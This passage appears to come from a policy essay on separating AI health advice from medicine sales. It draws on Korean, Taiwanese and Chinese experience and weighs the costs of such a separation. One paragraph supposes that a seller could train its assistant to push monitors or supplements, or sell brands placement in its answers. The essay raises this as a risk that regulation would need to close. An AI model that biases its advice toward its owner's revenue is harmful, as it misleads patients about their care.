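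An insurer has less reason to discourage treatment when going without it leads to an expensive illness. Cheap blood pressure tablets save the insurer money if they prevent a stroke that would have happened while the patient was still its customer. It has no such reason to favour an expensive drug that mainly relieves discomfort. Missing a treatment can also be more dangerous than taking a needless antacid, although patients and courts are more likely to notice a missed treatment.

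A public health service has the same budget pressure but no shareholders, and voters can punish it for refusing care. It could also pay an independent adviser a fixed fee that doesn't depend on how much money the advice saves. Auditors would then need to test for undertreatment with the same paired method, varying who pays for the medicine instead of who sells it.

### What separation would cost

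Separating advice from sales will probably inconvenience patients less with an app than it did with clinics. In South Korea, patients had to travel from the doctor to a pharmacy that might not stock the drug. Surveys found that transport and lost time made it harder to get care, although the inconvenience lessened as people got used to the system. An app can send a prescription to another pharmacy in seconds, and the patient can still have the medicine delivered.

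Combining advice and sales may also do less for patients' health than its defenders suggest. In Taiwan, Chen, Gertler and Yang found that when clinics had their own pharmacies, patients with diabetes or high blood pressure took their medicines no more reliably and had avoidable complications no less often. An app that holds a patient's whole record might do better, but its owner should be able to show this before claiming an exception.

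The loss of income is a more serious objection, because sales may keep the advice free. Suppose 30 of every 100 consultations end in a purchase with a $4 markup. The markup then brings in an average of $1.20 per consultation, or about $220 million a year at 500,000 consultations a day. The seller would lose all of this only if every one of those customers bought elsewhere, and many would still buy from the seller.

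A fee that replaced the sales income could be smaller than that income, because it would need to cover only the cost of giving the advice. An AI answer costs far less than a doctor's time, and most of the expense would come from any human review. Charging patients even a small fee would drive some of them away, probably the poorest first, so an insurer or a levy on pharmacies would be a better source of funding. A pharmacy might still offer free advice without earning sales income from it, to bring people to its app, but it would then have to maintain the firewall between advice and sales.

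The hardest problem to prevent is sellers replacing lost income from medicines with income from other sources. Korean hospitals turned to uninsured services, and Chinese hospitals turned to tests and inpatient stays. JD Health already sells advertising, consultations, medical devices and other health products. If a rule covered only the markup on medicines, the company could train its assistant to recommend a glucose monitor or a supplement instead, or charge brands more for a place in the assistant's answers. An assistant separated from the seller but funded by drug advertising would have much the same conflict of interest. The rule would therefore have to cover every payment that depends on what the user does after the conversation.

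Because Taiwan started in a few cities, it was at least possible to see what the rule changed and how clinics avoided it. A government could likewise separate AI advice from medicine sales in some provinces first, then compare those provinces with the others on what people are advised to buy, what they spend on health care in total and how often they later need hospital treatment.
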